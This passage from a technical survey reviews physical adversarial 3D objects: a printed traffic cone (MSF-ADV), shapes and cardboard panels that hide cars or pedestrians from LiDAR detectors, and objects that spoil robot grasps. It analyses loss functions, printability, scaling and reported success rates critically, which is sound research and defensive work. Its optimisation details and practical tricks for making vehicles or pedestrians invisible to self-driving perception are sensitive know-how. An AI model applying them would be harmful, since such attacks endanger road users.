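Lou and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, which should have made success easier, yet their rates for the older attacks under SOR are less than a quarter of the earlier ones. The settings probably explain much of this difference. To compare how visible the attacks were, they adjusted each one until it succeeded at least 96% of the time without a defence. An attack that only just fools the classifier changes the shape less and is more likely to fail when a defence alters the points. They also mention using point clouds as input to ε-ISO, which may work badly because the method was designed for clean, closed meshes. In their tests, ε-ISO disturbed the variation in local curvature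 about as much as Mesh Attack did, so the advantage that Miao and colleagues found did not reappear.

HiT-ADV alters a point cloud, so Lou and colleagues had to reconstruct a mesh before printing, a step that ε-ISO avoids. Broad deformations should survive reconstruction better than shifts of individual points, although printers and scanners make their largest relative errors in intricate areas.

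They printed and rescanned objects, and their pictures of the stages include scans that the classifier got wrong. They give neither the number of prints nor a success rate, so the pictures show only that some prints fooled the classifier. The supplement to *Hide in Thicket* says targeted attacks are more meaningful in physical settings but need larger deformations, and it reports no printed results for them. Tang and colleagues' 2025 test of printed shapes from their cage-based attack also lacks a success rate.

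## A traffic cone tested for printability

Mesh Attack and ε-ISO penalise rough surfaces partly to make the object printable, but the papers that introduced them do not measure printability separately from attack success. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measures the two separately. Its attack, MSF-ADV, changes the mesh of a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car so that a self-driving car's software fails to detect the object.

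Multi-sensor fusion (MSF) combines data from several sensors, here a camera and a LiDAR. Engineers had regarded it as a defence because they assumed an attacker could fool one sensor but not both. Colour hardly affects a LiDAR, but changing an object's shape alters both the LiDAR's distance measurements and the camera's image, so a single object can attack both sensors. The researchers left colour unchanged, partly because printing an adversarial colour pattern creates additional problems.

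The attack targeted two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. Both ran one neural network on the LiDAR data and another on the camera image, then combined the detections by fixed rules. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, since no rule can recover an object that neither detected.

### Smoothness of movement

MSF-ADV looks for an altered mesh $S^a$ that minimises

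$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda\, L_r(S^a, S)\big]$$

where $S$ is the original mesh. The adversarial loss $L_a$ adds up the two networks' confidence that an object is there. The average runs over simulated positions and small rotations $t$, as in expectation over transformation. $L_r$ is the realizability loss, and its weight $\lambda$ is 20. No vertex may move more than 2 cm along any of the three axes.

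Apollo's LiDAR network takes as input statistics about the points, such as how many fall in each cell of a grid. A point is either in a cell or not, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing and gives no gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced this in-or-out test with a steep but smooth curve. For a point well inside a cell, ordinary interpolation between cells gives a membership of 0.504, while their curve gives almost exactly 1 and still has a slope that the optimiser can use.

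The realizability loss has two parts:

$$L_r = \sum_i \sum_{q \in \Gamma(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert^2 \; + \; \beta_1 \big(\min_i z_i^a - \min_i z_i\big)^2$$

Here $\Delta v_i$ is the movement of vertex $i$ from its original position, $\Gamma(i)$ is the set of vertices that share an edge with it, and $z$ is height. The first part is a Laplacian loss on movements. Unlike the version in Mesh Attack, it penalises only uneven movement, not sharp edges in the original object.

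Suppose every vertex in a flat area has six neighbours. If a vertex and all its neighbours move 2 cm in the same direction, the differences are zero and that vertex adds nothing to the total. If the vertex moves alone, it differs from each neighbour by 2 cm, so each squared difference is 4 cm². The formula counts each edge from both ends, so the total is $6 \times 4 \times 2 = 48$ cm².

A patch that moves as one therefore has a loss of zero everywhere except along its rim, and the rim's share is small if the movement fades out gradually:

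| Movement | Vertices that move | First part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mesh shifts by 2 cm | All | 0 |
| One vertex moves 2 cm | 1 | 48 cm² |
| A bump 2 cm high drops by 0.2 cm with each ring of vertices | 271 | 48 cm² |

The broad bump has the same loss as the spike but moves 271 vertices. It will usually change many more laser hits and pixels, so optimisation should be more likely to produce it.

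The second part is meant to stop the cone from sinking into the road. It compares the lowest point of the new mesh with that of the old one, so it also penalises a cone that hovers. With the published weight of $\beta_1 = 0.001$, it has little effect. If the lowest point sinks by 2 cm, this part adds about 1/12,000 as much as the single displaced vertex in the table. Making $\beta_1$ ten times larger or smaller left the success rate at 100%. The 2 cm limit probably does more to keep the cone in place than this part does.

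In the finished cones, a vertex's movements along the three axes added up to 5.92 cm on average, out of the 6 cm the limit allowed, so most vertices must have moved almost the full 2 cm along every axis. The loss can still be low if large patches move in the same direction, with most of the loss along the seams between them.

In the digital test, Cao and colleagues inserted each altered object into 100 recorded driving scenes where the software detected the unaltered version. The attack succeeded in every scene for the cone and the bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes for the toy car, depending on the pair of networks. When random noise moved the cone's vertices about as far, the attack succeeded in only 8% of scenes, so the direction of the movements matters. However, the noise moved each vertex independently. Smooth random dents would have been a closer comparison, but the researchers did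 not try them.

### Four versions of the cone

To test printability, the researchers made the cones with and without the Laplacian loss, and with and without mesh simplification afterwards. The simplification method, quadric edge collapse decimation, removes edges one at a time by merging their two ends into a single vertex. It removes the edge with the smallest error first, with the error estimated as the sum of squared distances from the merged vertex to the planes of the surrounding triangles. In a flat area the merged vertex stays in the plane and the error is zero, so flat areas lose triangles before ridges do.

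| Measures used | Faces that intersect others | Average curvature | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.73% | 1.68 | 100% |
| Laplacian loss | 14.43% | 0.69 | 100% |
| Mesh simplification | 38.96% | 1.42 | 90% |
| Both | 0.46% | 0.67 | 92% |

Without either measure, nearly nine in ten faces passed through another face. A fine mesh would explain this. Two vertices 1 cm apart can swap places if each can move 2 cm, and the triangles between them then fold over or cut into their neighbours. The Laplacian loss discourages this by penalising the squared difference between the two movements, which is 16 cm² when the vertices move 2 cm in opposite directions.

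Cao and colleagues report that the Laplacian loss reduced self-intersection by 74.3% and curvature by 58.9%, but only the curvature figure is a relative reduction. The share of intersecting faces fell by 74.3 percentage points, from 88.73% to 14.43%, which is a relative reduction of 83.7%.

The curvature column also needs some caution. On any closed mesh without a hole through it, the angles missing at the vertices add up to 720°, however rough the surface is, because saddles cancel bumps. Average Gaussian curvature therefore measures roughness well only if it ignores the signs, and the paper does not specify whether its average does. The unaltered cone scored 0.72, so by this measure the cones made with the Laplacian loss were about as smooth as an ordinary one.

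At the chosen weight, the Laplacian loss had no visible effect on success. Simplification reduced successes by eight to ten in 100, probably because it runs after the optimisation and ignores which details fool the networks. Simplification alone improved self-intersection and curvature compared with using neither method, though less than the two versions that used the Laplacian loss. The paper's text nevertheless describes it as harmful to both. Combining the two methods removed far more intersections than either did alone, perhaps because the folds that remain on a smooth surface are small enough for simplification to merge away.

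A stronger smoothness penalty weakens the attack. Raising $\lambda$ from 20 to 200 reduced success to 65%, or 13 of 20 scenes. The example above suggests why. A single 2 cm bump has a smoothness loss of 0.0048 when lengths are in metres, as in the paper's settings. The weighted penalty is about 0.1 at $\lambda = 20$ and about 1 at $\lambda = 200$. A network's confidence usually runs from 0 to 1, so at the higher weight one bump can add as much to the total loss as the attack could remove by reducing a network's confidence to zero.

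Starting the optimisation from a displacement ten times larger also reduced success, to 45%. The paper gives no self-intersection figures for weights other than 0 and 20, so it doesn't show how much smoothness an attacker could gain before success starts to fall.

### Checks that every cone passed

All four versions passed a watertightness test and a check in PreForm, the file-preparation software from the printer manufacturer Formlabs, which together tested whether the cones could be printed at all. Even the cones with 88.73% of their faces intersecting passed both.

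The watertightness result provides little information about these particular shapes because MSF-ADV, like Mesh Attack, moves vertices without changing how the triangles connect. If the starting mesh is watertight, the altered mesh will also pass the test.

PreForm's approval also does not establish that a cone was printable in the shape the attacker computed. The software warns of irregularities when it opens a file and offers an automatic repair (Formlabs, *PreForm software issues and troubleshooting*), but the repair may rebuild an area incorrectly (Formlabs, *Preparing a valid model for PreForm*). Cao and colleagues do not report whether PreForm repaired any cones.

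Their result still conflicts with Miao and colleagues' warning that self-intersections can prevent an adversarial mesh from being printed. Other sources support this warning. Stratasys, which made their printer, lists self-intersections among the mesh problems that can affect a print, and *A Framework for Symmetric Self-Intersecting Surfaces* (2023) notes that intersecting faces lead to flaws in printed models.

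Attene (2016), in *As-exact-as-possible repair of unprintable STL files*, requires a printable file to have no self-intersections, to describe one connected solid unambiguously, and to have all its faces visible from outside. Most of the cones would fail, but these requirements apply to the file, and a printer can still print from an ambiguous file.

Of the 10,000 models that Zhou and Jacobson collected, 45% intersect themselves, yet they describe the models as successful prints, relying on the sharing site's users rather than on prints of their own. Some of these intersections are harmless combinations of separate parts, such as a head pushed into a body. But only 29% of the models have more than one part, so at least 16% must consist of a single part that intersects itself.

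### What a slicer does with intersecting faces

A slicer does not need to build the whole solid. It cuts each triangle in the mesh with a horizontal plane, which gives a short line segment, and joins the segments into closed loops (Livesu, Ellero and colleagues, 2017, *From 3D Models to 3D Prints*). The loops do not cross if the mesh is a clean solid, but they can if the mesh intersects itself, and the slicer then has to determine which areas to fill.

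According to a reply in *Slicing Algorithms*, a discussion on the printer company Ultimaker's forum, the company's slicer, Cura, does most of its repairs on these flat outlines and leaves the 3D mesh as it is. A mesh that fails a 3D check can therefore still produce usable layers.

How overlapping parts print depends on the filling rule. Suppose a line across one layer passes through two overlapping blocks, one from 0 to 10 mm and the other from 6 to 16 mm. The line crosses a wall at 0, 6, 10 and 16 mm. One rule switches between solid and empty at every wall, which leaves a gap from 6 to 10 mm. Another treats everything inside at least one block as solid, so it fills the line from 0 to 16 mm.

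| Stretch of the line | Blocks it lies in | Switching at every wall | Union of the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 mm | 1 | Solid | Solid |
| 6 to 10 mm | 2 | Empty | Solid |
| 10 to 16 mm | 1 | Solid | Solid |

Ultimaker's *Mesh fixes settings* describes a Cura option, "Union overlapping volumes", that applies the second rule. But in another forum thread, *model get empty part after slicing where 2 meshes intersect*, a user who got a hollow overlap found that the option made no difference.

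A slicer's wrong choice about the inside of an adversarial cone may not matter, because the sensors record only the outer surface. Suppose the line enters the cone at 0 mm, crosses a small fold between 1 and 2 mm, and leaves at 75 mm. If the slicer switches between solid and empty at every wall, the print has a hidden pocket 1 mm wide, but the outer surface is in the same place under both rules. Folds that stick out of the surface are riskier because the choice of rule can change the visible shape.

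The share of intersecting faces does not reflect how deep the intersections are, so a corner that pokes 0.1 mm through its neighbour counts as much as one that pokes through by 2 cm. It also does not show whether the slicer can handle the mesh. Attene found that some defects made common slicers fail or produce instructions that ruined the print, and that layer-by-layer repairs could not resolve complicated cases.

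Repairing the mesh before slicing can do more damage than the intersections would. According to Attene, the only way to fix intersecting faces in MeshLab at the time was to delete them and fill the holes. On the roughest cones, that would have removed almost nine tenths of the surface and destroyed the adversarial shape. Meshmixer rebuilt the whole mesh and distorted it slightly everywhere. Attene's method cuts the triangles along the lines where they cross and keeps only the parts visible from outside, so it leaves the surface a sensor would detect as the attacker designed it.

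Miao and colleagues are right that self-intersections can prevent printing, but the evidence from ordinary models suggests that they often don't. For adversarial shapes, the missing experiment is to print cones from all four rows of the table on one machine and compare the results. Miao and colleagues also claim that intersections disturb a 3D scanner, but the cone experiments don't test that either, because they used a LiDAR and a camera.

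### A full-size cube and a small cone

The researchers printed two kinds of object. Early in the project, when they had a car with a Velodyne HDL-64E, a high-end LiDAR, they tested a 75 cm adversarial cube printed at full size. They drove around it on a quiet road and ran the recorded point clouds through the LiDAR network from Apollo 2.5, then the latest version. The network detected the adversarial cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain cube of the same size in 84 of 99.

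The difference is large, but the frames show only one adversarial object. The plain cube was a box and the adversarial one was printed, so they may have differed in material as well as shape. The paper reports no camera results for the cube because the team lost access to the car before it could repeat the experiment with both sensors.

The team tested both sensors indoors. Printing a traffic cone 1 m high would have required an industrial printer, so they printed a plain cone and an adversarial one at a scale of 1:6.67, about 15 cm high. They placed the cones on a paper road in front of a smaller LiDAR, a Velodyne VLP-16, and an iPhone 8 Plus camera. They then enlarged the recorded point clouds to full size before passing them to the network.

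Both cones were tested at the same 20 random positions. The adversarial cone had been optimised against the LiDAR and camera networks of Apollo 5.5. The test in the second row uses an older LiDAR network but the same camera network, so the cone had still been optimised against one of the two networks.

| LiDAR network | Plain cone detected | Adversarial cone missed by both sensors | Missed where the plain cone was detected |
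|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 19 |
| Apollo 2.5 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14 of 16 |

This test is better controlled than the one with the cube because it compared the adversarial cone with a plain cone from the same printer. If the 20 trials were independent, the 95% interval for the main result would be about 70% to 97%. But the positions all lay within a square 6 cm wide, and every trial used the same adversarial cone, so the result is weak evidence of how another cone would do.

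The team also chose the square because the networks detected the plain cone most reliably there. At full scale, it corresponds to a distance of 3 to 3.5 m. The digital tests mostly used 7 m, which the researchers give as the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. A car at that speed could not stop in time if it first detected a cone at 3 m, so the small-scale test leaves out the distances at which detection would still prevent a collision.

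The team optimised the cone using images and point clouds from the indoor test setup as the background, rather than an arbitrary road. This matched the attack closely to its test conditions.

### What shrinking does to a 2 cm change

A movement of 2 cm on the full-size cone becomes $20 / 6.67 = 3.0$ mm on the small one. Cao and colleagues give the precision of their printer as 0.38 mm, so the largest movement along an axis was about eight times the printer's precision. They also tried tighter limits, though only on a computer:

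| Limit at full size | On the 1:6.67 print | Compared with 0.38 mm | Digital success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 3.0 mm | 7.9 times | 100% |
| 1 cm | 1.5 mm | 3.9 times | 93% |
| 0.5 cm | 0.75 mm | 2.0 times | 76% |

The printed cone had a comfortable margin over the printer's error. But at the tightest limit, that error could have been half as large as the change the printer was supposed to reproduce, and the attack was already weaker before printing. An error of 0.38 mm on the small print corresponds to 2.5 mm on a full-size cone, so a large printer with the same precision would reproduce the design more faithfully.

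The steps between layers are a smaller problem for this shape. Livesu and colleagues give their depth as $l\,|\cos\theta|$, where $l$ is the layer height and $\theta$ is the angle between the surface normal and the vertical. This cone is tall and its sides are steep, so $|\cos\theta|$ is at most about 0.24 if it tapers evenly from its 50 cm base. Layers of 0.2 mm would leave steps of up to about 0.05 mm, a sixtieth of the 3 mm movement.

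The LiDAR's distance errors don't shrink with the object, so enlarging the point cloud to full scale enlarges them too. An error of 1 cm indoors becomes 6.7 cm, more than three times the limit on vertex movement. Scans of the plain cone had the same errors and the networks still detected it at most positions, which suggests that the errors were tolerable. But a small adversarial cone may succeed or fail partly because of noise that a full-size one would not have.

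### Later perception systems

Cao and colleagues tested MSF-ADV only against networks from 2021 and earlier, and only on systems that merge camera and LiDAR data by fixed rules. Many research systems already used a neural network to merge the data, but the team left those for future work. By May 2021, the team had informed 31 companies that develop or test self-driving vehicles, according to the project page for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Nineteen had replied, and most of those said they were still investigating whether the attack affected them.

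Later attacks work against other kinds of sensor fusion. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) creates adversarial objects using only a detector's confidence scores, so the attacker doesn't need the detector's gradients. Its objects transfer between single-camera detectors and detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data.

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a defence but warned that a changed shape might affect radar too. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious attacks against multi-sensor fusion in autonomous driving*, extended the study of such attacks to systems that include radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar and found that moderate changes to the camera input alone severely degraded them. An extra sensor apparently gives little protection if the system relies mainly on the sensor under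 attack.

Retraining seems more promising, though the evidence is mixed. In 2021, Cao and colleagues retrained one camera network on adversarial benches, which lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 69%. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reported better results for newer models that merge several camera views into a map seen from above. Its attack, which changes colour instead of shape, cut the detection score of one model, BEVFormer-base, from 0.618 to 0.191. Retraining on 500 adversarial samples brought the score under attack back to 0.615. The score of a second model, CVT, fell from 0.609 to 0.307 and recovered to 0.567. Both models were retrained on examples of the same camouflage method, so these scores don't show how well they would perform against an altered shape.

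## LiDAR objects too large to print at full size

Cao and colleagues printed one adversarial cube at full size but had to shrink their traffic cone to 15 cm. Objects that hide a car or a person from a LiDAR detector are often much larger than a cone. Researchers now tend to test them by building something simpler by hand or printing a miniature, so the tested object often differs from the one they computed.

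### Object size and beam spacing

The object in Cheng and colleagues' experiments starts as a flattened sphere 1.4 m wide and 1 m high. A desktop printer can only handle objects 20 to 30 cm a side. Splitting the sphere along a grid of 30 cm cubes would take 5 × 5 × 4 cubes, or up to 100 pieces, though some corner cubes would be empty.

Cost rises quickly with size. At the same layer height and speed, a solid object twice as large in every direction needs about eight times as much plastic and time. In *AE-Morpher* (2024), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues noted that a printer for objects of about 60 × 58 × 38 cm cost $29,999. Five of the shapes they computed for hiding a car covered 2.8 m² on average when seen from behind, so even that printer would have had to make a typical one in at least nine pieces. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), a paper on attacks against cameras, lists industrial-grade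 3D printers among the complex equipment that attacks on LiDAR typically require.

Joining the pieces adds work and weak points but should hardly affect the LiDAR data. Four joints in a row that are each 1 mm out in the same direction would misplace the far end of the object by 4 mm, while the simulated LiDAR in *Agent-OBJ* has random distance errors of about 20 mm.

The sensor is also coarse from side to side. A LiDAR sends out beams at fixed angles, so the gap between neighbouring beams grows with distance. Zhu and colleagues give typical angles for sensors on cars as 0.1° to 0.4° horizontally and 0.17° to 2° vertically. At an angle of 0.2° and a distance of 50 m, the gap is

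$$s = d\tan\alpha = 50\ \text{m} \times \tan 0.2^\circ \approx 0.175\ \text{m}$$

This spacing is about 460 times the 0.38 mm precision of the printer that made the small cone. An object 60 cm wide would receive only three or four points in each row, and a bump the size of a fist could fall between two beams. A LiDAR at this distance therefore misses most of the detail that a good printer can reproduce. The handheld and desktop scanners in the earlier experiments on point-cloud classifiers resolve details of about a millimetre, so success with a scanner is weak evidence of success with a LiDAR.

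Cheng and colleagues found that starting from a larger sphere made the LiDAR attack stronger. Shapes that covered more area when seen from above also worked better against detectors that the optimisation had not used. An attacker therefore has a reason to make the object larger, which also makes it less practical to print.

### Irregular surfaces and small shifts

A small movement can change which parts of an object the beams hit. Suppose a beam points 2° below the horizontal and hits the tip of a spike that is 3 cm thick and sticks out 10 cm. If the sensor moves 1 m further away, the beam lands 3.5 cm lower, misses the spike and hits the surface behind it, so the recorded point moves back 10 cm relative to the object. On a flat vertical panel, the point would also move down 3.5 cm but stay at the same depth.

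Zhu and colleagues argue that a main reason adversarial objects fail against real LiDARs is that the optimiser makes the harmful changes at the vertices, but the beams mostly hit the faces between them. On an irregular surface with sharp protrusions, a point next to a vertex can be at a very different depth from the vertex. To check this, they moved a LiDAR back and forth in front of a plastic figurine and then a box. The figurine's point cloud changed a lot and the box's hardly changed, but they show the difference only in pictures and do not measure it.

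The remedy starts from a finished adversarial shape. The program finds the vertices that matter in simulated scans, widens them into flat strips or patches, and joins these into a simpler object. A beam that lands slightly off the original vertex still records nearly the same depth. This method is meant to reduce changes in the data, whereas expectation over transformation looks for a shape that tolerates them.

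The researchers tested the method on 200 shapes for each of two detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. They computed the shapes with a 2020 attack by James Tu and colleagues, which deforms a sphere to hide the car carrying it. All the shapes had worked in a digital test at 15 m. The researchers placed them in a driving simulator and counted each shape at each distance as one trial.

| Detector | Shape | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
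|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Original | 46.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| PointPillars | Flat-faced | 51.5% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 41.0% |
| PointRCNN | Original | 38.5% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 44.5% |
| PointRCNN | Flat-faced | 41.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 50.5% |

Switching to a more realistic simulator was enough to make about half the original shapes stop working at 15 m, before any had been fabricated. The flat-faced versions recovered much of that loss at 14 and 15 m. But their success against PointPillars fell from 84% at 15 m to 41% at 16 m, only 6.5 points above the originals. The flat faces helped much more near the distance the shapes were designed for than at other distances.

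A second simulation moved the sensor towards the car and counted the frames in which Apollo missed it. For five shapes, average success rose from 59.2% to 97.9% when the approach began at 10 m, from 66.4% to 88.2% at 15 m, and from 70.5% to 86.2% at 20 m. The gain of 38.64 points that Zhu and colleagues emphasise comes from the shortest approach. These five shapes may also have been unusually effective, since only about half of the 200 flat-faced shapes had hidden the car from PointPillars at 10 m. Seen from behind, the new versions had an average area of 0.9 m², compared with 2.8 m² for the originals.

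For the physical test, the researchers cut flat-faced shapes from cardboard by hand for less than $15. As a 16-beam LiDAR approached from about 12 m, PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of frames. It detected the same car in every frame when the car carried an ordinary piece of cardboard. In a later test with a different car, the miss rate was 80.8%. Hand-cut cardboard is far less precise than a print and still worked, which fits the calculation of beam spacing. The researchers never built an original shape for comparison, so the tests don't show how much the flat faces helped outside the simulator.

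The new shapes were also easier to print, judging by tests of one original and its reconstruction, although nobody printed them. The original failed PreForm's test and a watertightness test, and the reconstruction passed both. Zhu and colleagues also report that self-intersection, which they define as a proportion of all faces, fell from 1,987.5% to 0%. A proportion cannot exceed 100%, so they must have counted something else, perhaps the average number of crossings per face. The figure for their original therefore can't be compared with those for the cones in Cao and colleagues' experiment, which were true proportions.

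Smoothing each LiDAR scan before detection reduced the flat-faced shapes' success rate against PointPillars from 84% to 22.5%, but it also made the detector worse at finding ordinary objects. Average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 86.64% to 80.81% for cars and from 81.86% to 62.91% for cyclists.

### A plain sphere for comparison

Any bulky object on a car changes the car's point cloud, so a fair test of an adversarial shape also needs an ordinary shape of similar size. Cheng and colleagues included an ordinary shape in their 2025 study of how researchers test LiDAR objects. They found that earlier studies differed in methods, setups and hardware, and that few had shared their code, which made the results hard to reproduce or compare.

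The framework lets researchers change each part of an attack separately: the starting mesh, its position, the loss, the limits on its shape, and the detector. The standard procedure is to compute a shape using one part of KITTI, a collection of recorded driving scenes, then test it on another part, and then in CARLA, a driving simulator. Researchers also record the object's size, its smoothness and how far its vertices moved.

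Success is again the relative fall in average precision, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The table shows success rates, in percent, for a plain sphere, Tu and colleagues' 2020 attack and one version of Cheng and colleagues' attack on four of the five detectors Cheng's team tested.

| Detector | KITTI: sphere | KITTI: 2020 attack | KITTI: new attack | CARLA: sphere | CARLA: 2020 attack | CARLA: new attack |
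|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.34 | 22.35 | 35.22 | 48.28 | 50.83 | 56.31 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.50 | 6.99 | 31.98 | 41.21 | 27.88 | 38.66 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.16 | 21.47 | 29.79 | 32.01 | 29.57 | 32.02 |
| SECOND | 9.62 | 12.66 | 17.45 | 46.98 | 41.25 | 46.09 |

On KITTI, the new attack beat the sphere against every detector, by 8 to 20 points. In CARLA, it was clearly better only against PointRCNN. Against the other three detectors, the sphere matched or slightly beat it, and also beat the 2020 attack. Apparently, much of the effect that carried over from the recorded scenes to the simulator came from the object's bulk, which requires neither optimisation nor accurate printing.

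The computed shapes had a clearer advantage against PointPillars, the fifth detector. Cheng and colleagues simulated four driving situations in CARLA, such as a car cutting into the lane ahead. PointPillars' average score over the four was 0.59 with no object, 0.51 with the sphere, 0.48 with the 2020 attack and 0.34 with the new one. With noise added to the sensor data, it was 0.66 with no object, 0.36 with the sphere and 0.22 with the new attack. In the noisy scenes, the sphere alone thus lowered the score by about two thirds as much as the new attack did.

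Cheng and colleagues put the printed object on a small car and showed the real LiDAR scan beside a simulated one. They conclude that the simulation closely approximates the real world. They report no success rate and no test of a printed sphere, so this physical demonstration doesn't show whether a plain sphere would have worked as well. Their digital tests set the reflectivity of every point to zero, but a real LiDAR records how strongly each surface reflects the beam. This varies with the material and the sensor, so a plastic print could affect a detector in ways that these tests leave out.

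In a later comparison, *Agent-OBJ* reports that the attack behind the adversarial cone fooled a camera detector in 18.6% of trials and fooled both the camera detector and a fusion detector in 20.9%. An attack cannot fool both detectors more often than it fools either one, so at least one of these figures is wrong or uses a different definition.

The detectors in Cheng and colleagues' comparison date from 2018 to 2021, but newer ones may be no harder to fool. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested two recent detectors and two older ones and found them similarly vulnerable. Their attacks added, removed or moved points in recorded data, which gives an attacker more freedom than a solid object does. The study therefore does not show whether anyone could build an object that exploits the detectors'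 weaknesses.

### Ordinary objects in place of a human-sized print

Some researchers avoid printing altogether. In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to hide pedestrians from LiDAR detectors. A text-to-3D generator turns a written description of a person with an object into a shape, and their program repeatedly changes the description to lower the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is there.

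The researchers judged the human-sized generated shapes too difficult and costly to print, so they approximated the shapes with existing objects chosen from a pool of 13 kinds. The physical results therefore provide evidence about LiDAR detectors but not about printing.

The attack succeeded against PointRCNN in 94.6% of trials in simulation and 84.6% in the main physical test, which used a 128-beam LiDAR. Across all six detectors, the physical success rates ranged from 81.6% to 90.6%. The trials appear to be individual LiDAR frames. An attack succeeded if the detector drew no box around the pedestrian, or if the overlap between its box and the true one was less than a tenth of their combined volume. The researchers had retrained the detectors on real scans from the test site, so unfamiliar surroundings probably don't explain the misses.

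The 10-point gap between simulation and reality has several possible causes. The real objects only approximated the generated shape, and the sensor and surroundings were different. Physical success also fell as the number of beams rose, averaging 93.6% across the six detectors with 32 beams, 89.0% with 64 and 86.5% with 128. More beams give the detector more points on the person, which seems to make the person somewhat harder to hide.

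Much of the effect may come from carrying any bulky object. Random descriptions succeeded 71.0% of the time on average across the six detectors, compared with 87.7% for optimised ones. Covering part of a simulated pedestrian with plain cubes also worked in 52.3% to 80.4% of trials on average, depending on the part. Li and colleagues report no physical success rate for a person with an arbitrary object, so their physical tests do not measure how much the optimisation helps.

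Two of the same researchers later worked on *Agent-OBJ*, where the optimisation made a bigger difference. Its optimised pedestrians went undetected by both a camera detector and a fusion detector in 64.0% of trials, compared with 13.9% for pedestrians generated from random descriptions and 1.0% for ordinary generated pedestrians. Each trial was one of four viewing angles in one of 50 recorded frames. The researchers call the shapes physically plausible, but they built none of them and ran every test in simulation. They kept the pedestrians within 15 m, because beyond that a LiDAR returns so few points that detection suffers even without an attack.

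### Full-size starting shapes and 1:35 prints

TrustFlip, an attack from May 2026, came closer to a physical test of its computed shapes. It targets cars that share sensor data. Some of that data may be false, so defences compare the cars' reports and lower trust in any car whose report disagrees with the rest. TrustFlip uses an object that one car fails to detect while others detect it. The defence then lowers trust in an honest car whose sensor is working properly.

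In simulation, the strongest version caused one defence to wrongly treat the targeted car as untrustworthy in 87.8% of ten-frame sequences, compared with 12.9% when an ordinary car replaced the adversarial object.

The researchers optimised three kinds of shape: an altered car body, a small panel attached to an ordinary car, and a hollow structure about the size of a car. They judged that accurate full-size copies would require industrial manufacturing, so they built only the starting versions of the panel and the hollow structure at full size, by hand, and printed the starting and optimised versions of all three shapes at 1:35 scale. The table shows these tests alongside simulated results for PointPillars from before the cars combine their detections. Each trial is one frame.

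| Shape in simulation | Missed by the targeted car | Detected by another car | Full-size test | 1:35 print of the optimised shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 9.16% | 74.55% | – | – |
| Plain box the size of a car | 63.56% | 41.07% | None | None |
| Altered car body | 90.81% | 61.38% | None | Yes |
| Attached panel | 27.67% | 67.18% | Starting shape only | Yes |
| Hollow structure | 60.56% | 63.98% | Starting shape only | Yes |

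The full-size tests took place on a closed road with all vehicles parked. A 32-beam LiDAR scanned each object from behind and from the side, and PointPillars processed the scans. It detected no vehicle from behind and one from the side, as the researchers had intended. This shows that the basic idea can work with a real sensor and roughly built objects. The tests did not evaluate the optimised details, which the objects lacked, and the researchers published example scans without a success rate.

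The miniatures show that a printer can make the optimised shapes. At 1:35, the 4.4 m hollow structure is 12.6 cm long, small enough for a desktop printer. The optimisation could move its vertices at most 10 cm at full size, or 2.9 mm on the miniature, which is still several times the error of an ordinary filament printer.

A real LiDAR scanned the miniatures from behind. The car body and the panel produced clear outlines, and the hollow structure returned almost no points. These scans match the general shapes but are a poor test of the optimised details. Scaling up magnifies the sensor's errors, as it did for the small cone. A 1 cm error here becomes 35 cm at full size, more than three times the furthest any vertex of the hollow structure could move. The researchers report no detector results for the miniatures, so the scans don't show whether the printed shapes would fool a detector.

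The optimised shapes have therefore never been tested with a LiDAR at full size. This matters most for the altered car body, which had the strongest effect in simulation. Its starting shape is a normal car, which PointPillars usually detects, so the attack depends entirely on changes that the researchers could reproduce only in miniature. They leave tests of industrially made, full-size versions to future work.

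## Printed objects that make robots fail

Most objects that a robot arm handles fit inside a desktop printer, so researchers can print an optimised shape at full size and test it on a real robot, which few of the LiDAR teams could do. A LiDAR attack depends mainly on where the object's surface is, but a gripper's hold also depends on weight, balance and friction, and all three can be wrong even when the printed shape is perfect. Some researchers avoid most of these problems by keeping the shape simple and adding a pattern that misleads the robot's camera.

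### Shapes that slip out of a gripper

In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) start with an object and one grasp that works, then change the object's shape so that this grasp fails. This stretches the usual meaning of an adversarial object, because the grasp fails mechanically whether or not a model misjudges the shape. PointNetGPD, a network that rates grasps from point clouds, also often failed to identify the spoiled grasps as bad.

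A finger that presses on a surface with force $N$ can hold at most $\mu N$ along it, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. The simulations use $\mu = 0.6$. To hold a 1 kg object by two flat, opposite sides, each finger must therefore press with at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu} = \frac{1 \times 9.8}{2 \times 0.6} \approx 8.2\ \text{newtons (N)}$$

This is enough only if the centre of mass lies directly below or on the line between the fingers. Otherwise the weight also twists the object, and the fingers have to press harder to stop it from turning. The attack makes use of this by minimising

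$$\mathrm{LC} + 10{,}000\,\mathrm{GS} + 50\,\mathrm{Lap}$$

Lift capability (LC) is the object's weight divided by the force the fingers need to hold it. Grasp stability (GS) is the size of the weakest push or twist that would break the grasp, and tilting the surface under a fingertip can reduce it. Lap, a Laplacian loss, is the only term that also helps with printing.

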